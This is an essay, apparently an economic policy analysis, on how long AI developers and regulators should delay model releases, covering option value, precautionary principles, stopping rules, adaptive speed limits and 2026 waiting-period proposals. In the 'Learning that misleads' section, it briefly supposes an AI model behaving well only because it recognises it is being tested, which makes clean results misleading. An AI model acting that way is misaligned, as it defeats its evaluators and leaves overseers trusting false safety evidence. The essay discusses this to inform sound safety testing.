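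| Chance of catastrophe today | Falls by 10% a year | Falls by 50% a year | Falls by 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Waits are longest when the initial risk is high and falls slowly. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he recommends developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it fully. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still regards Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent.

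The 97 percent threshold comes from adding up years of life without regard to who gets them. Bostrom notes that the risk can also be read as the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. The same arithmetic would justify killing 97 percent of people today so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, which most people would reject. The threshold also depends on superintelligence ending ageing soon after launch.

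Barnett gives most weight to people alive today, because nobody can predict effects over billions of years. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime.

Bostrom's daily figure gives a lower toll of about 62 million deaths a year, or 620 million in a decade. One percentage point of extinction risk equals about 80 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive. So if AI would prevent every death, removing one point of risk would be worth a delay of about 15 months. A three-month delay would have to remove about a fifth of a point to be worthwhile.

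Delaying a single model does far less harm than delaying AI as a whole. Suppose the delay set medical progress back by one day, and that this progress would eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths. About 17,000 more people would die. That is still a serious loss, equal in expected deaths to a two-in-a-million chance of human extinction, so a company can't justify a delay just by saying it is being careful.

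Barnett doubts that delay reduces the risk much. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer mainly because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. In the running example, Barnett is claiming that K, the chance that use reveals a danger, is much larger than L.

Supporters of delay reply that waiting has option value because AI may change the world irreversibly and researchers are still learning about it. Barnett objects that nobody has shown that a more cautious Industrial Revolution would have been better. But that example tests the argument only if people in the eighteenth century could have used a delay to learn how factories would change society. AI researchers can study a finished model before its release, so the comparison is weaker for a short delay before release than for a long pause in building new models.

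Under Bostrom's formula, waiting is worthwhile only if safety work reduces the risk during the delay. Without that progress, the best choice would be to launch at once or, if the risk is above the 97 percent threshold, never to launch.

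## When the probabilities are unknown or the harm is catastrophic

Nobody knows the chance that a real model is dangerous as precisely as the running example assumes. Commey's ranking of release policies also depended on the inputs chosen. A developer that asks three experts how likely a new capability is to be dangerous might get estimates of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4.

| Chance of danger | Release now | Wait, tests catch half of dangers | Wait, tests catch all | Better choice |
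|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16 | 8.75 | 9.5 | Release now |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | Wait |
| 0.4 | −12 | 0 | 6 | Wait, if tests catch more than half |

The second and third experts agree that the developer shouldn't release today. The first disagrees, and better tests won't change that, because even perfect tests make waiting worth only 9.5, less than releasing now. The case for waiting at a probability of 0.2 is also fragile. If tests catch half of dangers, releasing now is better when the probability is below 2 in 11, or about 18 percent.

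A developer that trusts the experts equally can use their average, about 0.22. Waiting for tests that catch half of dangers is then worth 4.6, and releasing now is worth 2.7. If the developer cares only about the average result, the disagreement matters only if someone might settle it. Suppose a year of research would show which expert is right, but nothing more about the model. The developer would then release in the first two cases and hold back in the third, for an average value of (8 + 2 + 0)/3, or 3.3. This is more than the 2.7 from releasing now, so settling the disagreement can justify a delay even if no test finds the danger.

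The size of the harm matters as much as its probability. If a dangerous model would do harm d a year and tests are perfect, waiting is better when the chance of danger exceeds 5/(d − 5). When d is 40, this threshold is one in seven. When d is above 105, even the first expert should wait, and when d is 4,000, the threshold is about one in 800.

### The precautionary principle

People often appeal to the *precautionary principle* to defend caution under uncertainty. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that might be serious or irreversible. Under strong versions, regulators must ban or restrict any activity with an uncertain risk of significant harm. Stewart, in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, rejects the strong versions on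 the grounds that uncertainty alone doesn't justify precaution. But Stewart also thinks that before regulators allow a risky activity, they should consider the value of gathering more information, which is close to the argument from option value.

In the running example, the strong principle and option value often lead to the same choice, as they do when the chance of danger is 0.2 and tests are good. They differ when the danger is unlikely or nobody will learn anything. If the chance of danger is 0.05, a developer following the strong principle gives up 6.5 by holding its model back until perfect tests clear it. If the chance is 0.2 and tests are useless, the developer never releases the model and gives up 4. Option value favours immediate release in both cases.

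Gollier (2001), in *Precautionary principle*, points out that the principle conflicts with the advice to look before you leap. If people will soon know more about a risk, they may do better to wait before paying to prevent it. A power company deciding whether to buy equipment that cleans its exhaust faces this conflict. The conflict is much weaker for an AI release, because holding the model back is a precaution that also gives people time to learn more about the risk.

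Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*, find that the irreversibility effect supports keeping more flexibility when uncertainty is greater. They still call the economic basis for this idea weak, because other effects can outweigh the irreversibility effect. For example, people who face a more uncertain future may want to leave more wealth for it, which could favour using a productive technology sooner.

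The dictionary entry *Precautionary principle* (Gollier and Treich, 2008) adds ambiguity aversion, the dislike of not knowing the odds. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix. A developer with this attitude might give the most pessimistic expert half of the weight and the others a quarter each. The chance of danger is then about 0.26, and releasing now is worth −1 instead of 2.7. ("Rules for deciding when to stop waiting" covers rules that look only at the worst case.) However, economists disagree about how an ambiguity-averse person should update on new evidence, and in some models such a person makes a plan and later abandons it, which complicates an argument based on learning.

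Gollier and Treich also warn that interest groups can exploit a lack of evidence, for example to protect an industry from competition. A company that sells hosted models might call for precaution about a rival's open weights to limit competition.

### Sunstein's objection to irreversibility alone

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed two narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under the first, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Under the second, they should take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. Sunstein later described the first as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while information arrives. In the running example, the premium is the first year's expected benefit of 2.

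But irreversible changes are common. Sunstein (2008), *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the examples of spending an afternoon playing tennis instead of working and losing a wisdom tooth, neither of which calls for a special principle. Sunstein concludes that an irreversible change must also be harmful and large to justify one, and at first describes irreversibility as "a kind of amplifier" of how serious a harm is.

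In the running example, with a 0.2 chance of danger and perfect tests, waiting is better only if a dangerous model would do more than 30 in harm a year. If the harm is 25 a year, releasing now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 8, so the developer should publish the weights immediately, even though it can't take them back.

Precautions can cause irreversible losses too. Sunstein gives the example of a country that replaces some coal power with nuclear power, which brings lasting risks. Similarly, if a developer withholds a model that could have saved patients, their deaths are an irreversible loss. Sunstein thinks the economic idea of option value still gives the precautionary principle a distinct meaning, but whether a precaution is justified depends on the likelihood and size of the losses on every side.

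Sunstein's second conception of irreversibility concerns losses different in kind from anything that could make up for them, such as the extinction of a species. The running example can't represent such losses because it measures benefits and harms on one scale.

American environmental law offers a way to account for irreversibility without banning anything. Federal agencies must discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" in a proposed action, and courts require them to do so before committing to it. A developer could publish a similar statement before releasing a model's weights.

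### When the first clear signal is the disaster

In the earlier case where a dangerous model does a single harm of 80 soon after release, the developer learns from public use in time only if a warning, such as a failed attack, comes first. Suppose the developer responds to a warning by switching off its hosted model before anyone gains or loses anything. Releasing now is then worth 4 plus 12 times the chance of a warning. Waiting for perfect tests is worth 8, so releasing now is better only if that chance is above one in three.

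Years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety when disasters are rare. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, ten years without a disaster lower the probability of danger from 20 percent to 13 percent if a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. If it would take 100 years, ten such years lower the probability only to 18 percent, and one year lowers it only to 19.8 percent.

Years without a disaster are weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a disaster has the same chance of happening every year. After ten years without one, we can rule out only yearly chances above about 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After a century, we can rule out chances above about 3 percent. The evidence is even weaker for AI, because most of the years without a disaster came before the newest models existed.

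### Weitzman's fat tails

The size of the worst harm can matter more than the chance of an ordinary one. Suppose the 0.2 chance of danger in the running example is made up of a 0.1 chance of a harm of 40 a year, a 0.05 chance of 80, a 0.025 chance of 160, and so on, with the chance halving each time the harm doubles. Each size then adds 4 to the expected yearly harm. A developer that counts only the first two sizes gets 8, less than the benefit of 10, and releases the model. Counting the third raises the expected harm to 12, so the developer doesn't release it, and counting every size makes the total infinite.

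If each doubling in size made the harm ten times less likely instead, the total would be 9, and the first two sizes would account for 96 percent of it, so the developer could ignore the rest.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that possible catastrophes tend to have "fat tails", meaning that the probability of an outcome falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcome gets worse. People have to estimate how a system behaves from experience that includes few or no extreme events. Even if they update correctly, they remain unsure of the system's basic parameters, and this uncertainty raises the probability of extreme outcomes in their best forecast.

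Weitzman combined 22 studies of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. On average, they gave about a 5 percent chance of more than 7°C of warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 10°C. After allowing for gases released by thawing soils, Weitzman assumed a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures extremely crude.

The argument also depends on how people value losses. A dollar means more to someone who has little, and in the usual economic models its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman (2011) explains that if damages rise faster than their probabilities fall as outcomes get worse, the expected loss has no limit. Weitzman calls this the "dismal theorem" and avoids an infinite result by putting a finite value on preventing the end of civilisation, much as governments put a value on reducing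 the risk of a death. That value is probably very large, but nobody knows what it is, and the results depend heavily on it.

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) replied that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude many uncertain situations. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, Nordhaus thinks the right response also depends on whether society can use new knowledge to prevent the event. If people can see a disaster coming and stop it, its worst outcomes become less likely.

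Anthoff and Tol tested the theorem on estimates of the damage from carbon emissions. Two of three widely used climate models didn't support it, but the third did at low discount rates. Anthoff and Tol also couldn't rule it out using a wider collection of published estimates. Dethier thinks Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree more about which possibilities should count in a political decision than about evidence or theory.

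Taken literally, the theorem would stop a developer from ever releasing an AI model. Weitzman says this kind of exposure "can never be fully learned away", in a passage quoted by The Old Canard (2014). No test could then make a model safe enough to release. But withholding a model might also have a fat tail, for example if the model could have helped stop a pandemic, and nobody can rank two choices that both have unlimited expected losses. It is more useful to check whether the verdict changes when the analysis includes worse outcomes. If it does, as it did when a third size of harm was added, a single expected value isn't a sound basis for release.

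### How much catastrophic risk people would accept

The running example counts only average results, but people may also care about risk. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) studies how long society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year with a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. People can stop at any time, after which growth and risk both end. They should continue for as long as

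growth rate > yearly risk × value of a year of life,

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of a year's consumption. With these rates, they should stop when that multiple reaches 10. Suppose it starts at 6.

| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | Years before stopping | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
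| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The first row matches the result that surprised Jones. SIEPR's *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise* reports that people with a coefficient of 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone for a 50-fold rise in consumption. At 2 or more, extra consumption soon adds little to people's satisfaction, so they are unwilling to risk their lives for it. Pindyck's range for society, 2 to 5, therefore implies a low tolerance for extinction risk.

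Risk aversion seemed to have the opposite effect in Gollier and colleagues' model, where a coefficient above 1 could make the prospect of learning a reason to use more of a risky product now. But Gollier and colleagues calculate how expected news changes early use, while Jones calculates how much known risk is worth taking. Acemoglu and Lensman note that Jones's model includes no learning about the risk. A high coefficient is therefore a reason to avoid a catastrophic gamble even if nobody will learn more, which is a different argument from option value.

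### Learning that misleads

The earlier proof that quasi-option value can't be negative assumes that the developer knows how reliable its evidence is. Suppose a test is no better than a coin toss, but the developer trusts it completely. In the running example, the developer then withholds half of the safe models and releases half of the dangerous ones, so waiting for the test is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 30 = 1, compared with 2 for waiting a year with no test. If the chance of danger is 0.4, a trusted test that passes every model causes a larger loss, because the developer releases at an expected value of −6 when it would otherwise never release, which is worth 0.

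The climate researchers Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster described a version of this in 2008 and called it "negative learning," meaning that new information moves scientists' beliefs away from the truth. One of their cases is the ozone layer. Around 1980, improved models predicted less and less damage from chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, caused by chemical reactions that the models had left out.

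AI developers could make the same kind of mistake. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, each clean result makes its developer more confident in a false conclusion. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model of learning, new information can change or even reverse the meaning of earlier signals. A developer can guard against the mistake by having outsiders run different kinds of tests and by keeping old results to reinterpret later.

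Chlorofluorocarbons also show that a danger can go untested because nobody has imagined it. Manufacturers adopted them in the 1930s because they were neither poisonous nor flammable, and the tests for toxicity and flammability were accurate. Nobody looked for damage to the ozone layer until the 1970s, and another year of the same tests would not have revealed it.

A developer can't plan a signal for a danger it hasn't thought of. If a quarter of the danger in the running example is of this kind, L can't rise above three quarters, however good the tests are. A longer delay helps only if it gives people time to think of new dangers. Against the dangers they still miss, the developer's best protection is to start with few users, watch for anything unexpected and keep the power to withdraw the model. So dangers nobody has imagined are a stronger argument for hosted access over open weights than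 for a longer delay, unless the first sign of one would be a catastrophe.

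## Rules for deciding when to stop waiting

So far the developer in the running example has chosen one delay and kept to it. In practice, a developer that finds nothing after testing a model for a year has to choose again between releasing it and testing longer, so it needs a rule for when to stop.

Suppose a model will be useful for five years and, if it is dangerous, each year of testing has an even chance of revealing this. The developer releases it on a planned date unless tests have found a danger by then. Releasing at once is worth 2 a year for five years, or 10. Catching every danger would add 6 to the value of each year after release. One year of tests would catch half of all dangers, so each of the four remaining years would be worth 2 + 6 × 1/2 = 5, for a total of 20. Two years of tests would catch three quarters of dangers, but with only three years of use left, the total falls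 to 19.5. With three years of tests, it falls to 14.5. The developer should therefore plan to wait one year.

It can reach the same answer by looking only one year ahead. Let p be the current chance that the model is dangerous and r the number of years of useful life left. Waiting another year gives up that year's expected benefit, 10 − 40p. In return there is a chance of p × 1/2 that the danger shows itself during the year, which saves a net loss of 30 in each of the r − 1 years after it. So the developer should wait another year only if

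p × 1/2 × 30 × (r − 1) > 10 − 40p.

Waiting another year is worthwhile if the harm that the year's news may avert exceeds the year's expected benefit from access. This is Bernanke's rule for a single project, applied again each year with an updated probability.

| Years of testing with no sign of danger | Chance of danger | Harm that another year's news may avert | Next year's expected benefit | Value, at the outset, of planning to release at this point |
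|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 11% | 5 | 5.6 | 20 |
| 2 | 6% | 1.8 | 7.6 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.5 | 8.8 | 14.5 |

Each clean year makes danger less likely and leaves fewer years to protect, so the values in the third column fall while those in the fourth rise. Once release is the better choice under the rule, it remains so, and looking one year ahead is therefore enough.

The exact date matters much less than the decision to wait at all. A developer that could choose any month would wait about 17 months, but this would be worth only 20.6, compared with 20 for a year. The speed of learning doesn't change the answer much either. A developer choosing in whole years should wait one year if tests reveal more than one danger in twelve each year. If the share revealed each year is constant, waiting two years is never better than waiting one, and the two are equally good only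 when that share is one in three.

The initial chance of danger matters more. If it is 0.3, releasing at once is worth −10, waiting one year is worth 10, and waiting two years is worth 14.25, so the developer should plan to wait two years.

The rule also covers a developer that no longer learns anything from its tests, as happened with Anthropic's most concrete tests of Model 2. The left side is then zero, so the developer has no reason to keep waiting for information. It should release the model if the expected benefit is positive and withhold it if the expected benefit is negative. A developer that withholds the model should say so instead of describing an indefinite hold as a delay. It can still reconsider if defences improve enough to make the expected benefit positive.

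A rule that looks only one year ahead can fail when decisive information arrives later than that. Suppose a year of testing would reveal nothing, but a method available in two years would settle the question for certain. Under the rule, the developer would release now, because waiting the first year loses 2 and reveals nothing. But waiting both years is worth 3 × 8 = 24, compared with 10 for releasing now. A developer that expects a particular result on a particular date should compare releasing now with waiting until that date.

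### A cap that moves with the evidence

The rule above suits a developer that sees its own test results and accounts for every harm. But a regulator knows less about the model than the company does, and the company usually wants to release more than society would. The June 2026 version of *Technology Speed Limits* is about what a regulator can do in this situation.

Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish learning *by doing*, as a technology scales up through wider use or further development, from learning *by waiting*, as time passes with the scale unchanged. The two can interact. For example, a side effect might become visible only after many people have used a technology for several years, so neither a long small trial nor a short large one would find it. Once the scale has increased, nobody can reduce it, as with open weights.

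They propose an *adaptive speed limit*. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows. It lets the company scale up to that level free of charge, but no further. When the regulator learns something, from use or from the passage of time, it recalculates the limit for the next period.

Of all the rules a regulator could choose, this one gives the best guarantee in the worst case, meaning the least favorable combination of what the company might privately know and want. The regulator still averages over the possibilities that the model is safe or dangerous. If it looked only at the worst outcome, it would never allow the model in the running example, because a dangerous model always loses 30 a year. The regulator assumes nothing about what the company will find out, except that the company knows at least as much as the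 regulator does.

The idea behind the proof is fairly simple. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than its own plan, and the company, being eager, will follow that plan by going up to the limit. If the company does know more, it may stay below the limit, but only because it has seen bad news or thinks some may be coming. Society has at least as much to lose from the harm and no more to gain from going ahead, so a pause that is good for the company is also good for society. Either way, society does at least as well as it would under the regulator's own plan.

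For example, in the irreversible two-year release from "What waiting teaches and what only release teaches", the best plan was to start with two thirds of users, which was worth 4.67 against 4 for releasing to everyone at once. A regulator would therefore set its first limit at two thirds. Now suppose the company has tested the model privately, knows for certain whether it is dangerous, and would bear enough of the harm to withhold a dangerous one. Society gets 13.3 under the limit but would get 16 without it, because the company would release a safe model to everyone immediately. So the limit gains 0.67 if the company is ignorant and loses 2.7 if it is well informed and careful. The guarantee is a kind of insurance, and a regulator with good reason to trust a company's tests might not want it.

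Among rules that offer the full guarantee, the plain limit is also the only one a regulator would never want to replace later, at least when the technology has a finite number of levels. A rule that adds payments as the company nears the limit can offer the same guarantee, but the regulator would later want to cancel those growing payments because they encourage a company that has seen trouble to carry on. This matters because a company that expects the regulator to change the rule can speed up or stall to influence the next one.

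Two years earlier, the same economists reached a different rule in *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024). They consider a company that learns only by developing the technology further, and a regulator that counts tax revenue as a gain. In this setting, the best guarantee comes from a fixed tax with a hard quota. The company pays a single fee to take part and has to stop when it reaches the quota. Because further development adds no tax, the company stays free to respond to bad news by stopping early.

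The quota guards against "weak optimism". Suppose the regulator instead charged a steady tax on each unit of development. If the possible harm is a rare disaster, the company becomes slightly more hopeful the longer none occurs, perhaps just hopeful enough to continue when the regulator, with the same evidence, would stop. Losses in that case have no limit. If the regulator learns too, its quota should change with its beliefs, which is close to the later paper's result. The later paper adds time as a source of learning, so the limit governs the speed of development as well as its final level. It also drops the fee, since the regulator no longer cares about revenue.

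The proposals in both papers depend on a regulator that can see how far a technology has spread and enforce an absolute limit. A regulator could plausibly do this for hosted access. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also think, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments was premature, because continued scaling has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. So a limit that moves with evidence can also turn out to be loose.

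### Testing first, then approval or withdrawal

In the May 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro and colleagues reach a simpler policy by focusing on disagreement. They assume a developer that honestly believes its AI model is safer than society thinks.

The usual economic remedy for harm to others is a tax equal to the harm. A developer that must pay for damage after it happens will make the right choice if it and society agree on the odds, but may not if they disagree. Suppose society puts the chance of danger in the running example at 0.3 and the developer puts it at 0.1. Society expects harm of 12 a year, more than the benefit of 10. The developer expects to pay only 4 a year, so it releases the model even though it is liable for all the harm.

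A tax charged in advance on the harm the regulator expects avoids this problem. But to get the size of each trial right, the regulator has to adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs, with higher rates for more optimistic developers. Nobody can observe those beliefs, so every developer has a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. If all developers face the same rate, optimists run trials that are too large and pessimists run trials that are too small.

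Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer limits on the number of users. In the first stage, the regulator either allows full release or confines the model to a capped trial, called a *regulatory sandbox*. In the second stage, it uses the results to approve general release or order the developer to withdraw the model. The developer's beliefs no longer matter much, because even the most optimistic developer can't exceed the limit. More than 50 financial regulators have adopted sandboxes since Britain's did in 2015, and the European Union's AI Act also provides for them.

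The size of the trial depends on what a result would be worth. If κ is the number of users that guarantees a result, N is the number of potential users and α measures how quickly extra users stop adding information, the best size is

κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)),

up to a maximum of κ. Λ is the expected later gain from an informative trial divided by the expected loss from letting everyone use the model during the first period. Suppose a tenth of users guarantees a result, α is one half and the chance of danger is 0.3. The first year of a full release would lose 2 on average, and knowing the truth is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 in the second year, so Λ is 3.5 and the trial should include the full tenth. If the chance of danger is 0.9, a full release would lose 26 to gain 1, and the trial should include only about 0.4 percent of users.

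This works because the regulator can reverse the trial. If nobody can reverse a release, Guerreiro and colleagues say the policy reduces to allowing a model if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and forbidding it otherwise. This is the now-or-never rule, and it follows because they represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight. That also leaves out the possibility of releasing the model later or protecting the people who don't have it yet. In the running example, where the developer could still choose the second year's scale, an irreversible trial with a tenth of users was worth 7.6 if it was sure to reveal a danger, compared with 4 for release to everyone. Their general policy is therefore a good guide for hosted models, but the now-or-never rule is a poor one for open weights.

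### Three kinds of waiting period

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a framework for handling dangerous capabilities. Thresholds like those OpenAI applied to Astra tie a model's release to its test results. OpenAI launched Astra once it judged the safeguards strong enough, with no deadline that could have ended the wait sooner. Anthropic has likewise paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for catching misuse improve, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

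A threshold fits the stopping rule better than a fixed period because it ends the wait when something has changed. Its weakness is that the company writes and grades the test, and profits from the result. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws should make it harder for a company to drop a threshold quietly, but they don't let an outsider decide when the wait ends.

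On paper, the wait under the US government's framework ends automatically when a time limit runs out. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency heads the programme, which evaluates models' offensive cyber skills, according to LawAI, a research group on law and AI. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that taking part is voluntary and that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

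In practice the rules are less clear. When the framework was nearly final in July, the review process, the models covered and whether the scheme was really voluntary were all uncertain (Hess 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). The government still hadn't published it in October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so developers couldn't tell what would satisfy it. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June also showed that officials could stop a model by other means, with no end date.

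The third kind restricts what a developer does with its own model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law on frontier AI, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The wait doesn't forbid release, so it is almost the reverse of Patel's 90 days of public use, but both proposals aim to limit heavy internal use.

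Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself, during which its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)).

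| | What people hope to learn | What ends the wait | Who decides | Does it lapse by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's critical threshold, as applied to Astra | Whether the model has reached a dangerous level of skill | Safeguards that OpenAI judges sufficient | OpenAI | No |
| US framework | How good the model is at cyberattacks | The end of the access period, at most 30 days | Formally the developer | Yes |
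| Amodei's proposed law | Whether a stronger model is safe to use in building the next | 60 to 90 days | An agency, which can lengthen it | Yes, unless the agency acts |
| Anthropic's own version | The same | 14 days | Anthropic | Yes |

The second column overstates the role of learning in the last two rows. Amodei presents the wait mainly as a way to keep AI-assisted development from accelerating out of control, and learning is a by-product. The wait may not slow development much either. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*,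 the first of the two essays, had hoped pacing might gain a year or two. These results come from one forecasting model, but the mechanism is plausible, since a wait on one use of one AI model doesn't restrict anything else.

The right length for a waiting period depends on how fast the people in charge learn, so a law that sets only a number of days leaves out part of the calculation. In the five-year example, where a year of tests catches half of all dangers, a 30-day wait at the same rate of learning would be worth about 11.5, compared with 10 for releasing at once and 20 for waiting a full year. If government testers with classified knowledge could catch half of all dangers within the 30 days but would learn nothing more after that, the 30-day wait would be worth 24.6 and a year's wait only 20. If they kept learning at the same pace after the 30 days, the best wait would be about five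 months.

If the waiting period ends without an answer, the sensible default is whatever would be right if nobody had learned anything. That means releasing the model if the chance of danger is 0.2 and continuing to hold it if the chance is 0.3. The default also affects incentives. A developer whose model goes out automatically on day 31 gains by being slow to hand over access, while an agency that must sign before any release can avoid blame by never signing.

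### Capture and endless extension

Every such scheme faces the criticism that the companies it governs will shape it. Economists call this *regulatory capture*, and Guerreiro and colleagues name it as a significant risk for AI, along with compliance costs that could stifle innovation. A waiting period may ruin a small company even if a large one can easily afford it.

In October, David Sacks, who shaped the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, criticized a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). This is a good objection to a fixed threshold,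 since ordinary models pass it as computing gets cheaper, but a much weaker objection to waiting periods themselves. Amodei's November principles apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a threshold that rises with the best models would exempt start-ups.

Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, recounts that Sacks had also told the companies in September that they were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. The reply is that, as in the earlier two-company example, each company does better by releasing first whatever its rival does. Amodei's own conduct fits this, since Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay but won't adopt one of 60 to 90 days without assurance that its competitors will do the same. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this indefensible, arguing that if the company really thinks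 it may be on course for catastrophe, it should take any delay it can get, unconditionally, and that 14 days for each of six generations of models adds up to only 84 days.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing essays by technology executives, accepts that Amodei's worry may be sincere but doubts that it matters. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that a company's moral concerns can't be reconciled with its interests, and that Anthropic wasn't worried enough to delay selling its shares to the public. Amodei compares outside evaluators at AI companies to bank supervisors, and Karpf answers that bank supervisors have an effect because governments can impose serious penalties. That seems right, and it is a reason to prefer the November proposal, under which testers could block a release or internal training, to the voluntary steps that came with it. Amodei also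 wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws and wants existing liability to remain, whereas a company seeking protection from regulation would normally want stricter state laws blocked and its liability reduced. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports both of Amodei's positions but calls Anthropic's own safety standard woefully inadequate.

The other criticism is that temporary waits don't end. An agency that can substantially extend a 60-day period may do so every time, because officials get blamed for disasters but rarely for lost benefits. In the five-year example, a one-year wait is still better than immediate release unless the chance that it becomes permanent is above one half. With a useful life of two years, that limit falls to one fifth. The risk of endless extension therefore matters most for models that will soon be out of date.

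Third Way's *Check Before Launch* offers a partial remedy. It calls for mandatory evaluation before release, with early access for the defenders of critical infrastructure, but says that any decision to block or release a model must be time-bound and reversible. The stopping rule suggests that whoever extends a wait should also have to say what they expect to learn or fix in the extra time, and how likely that is. An agency that can't answer has no case for waiting another 60 days. It may still have a case for a ban, but it would have to defend that openly.
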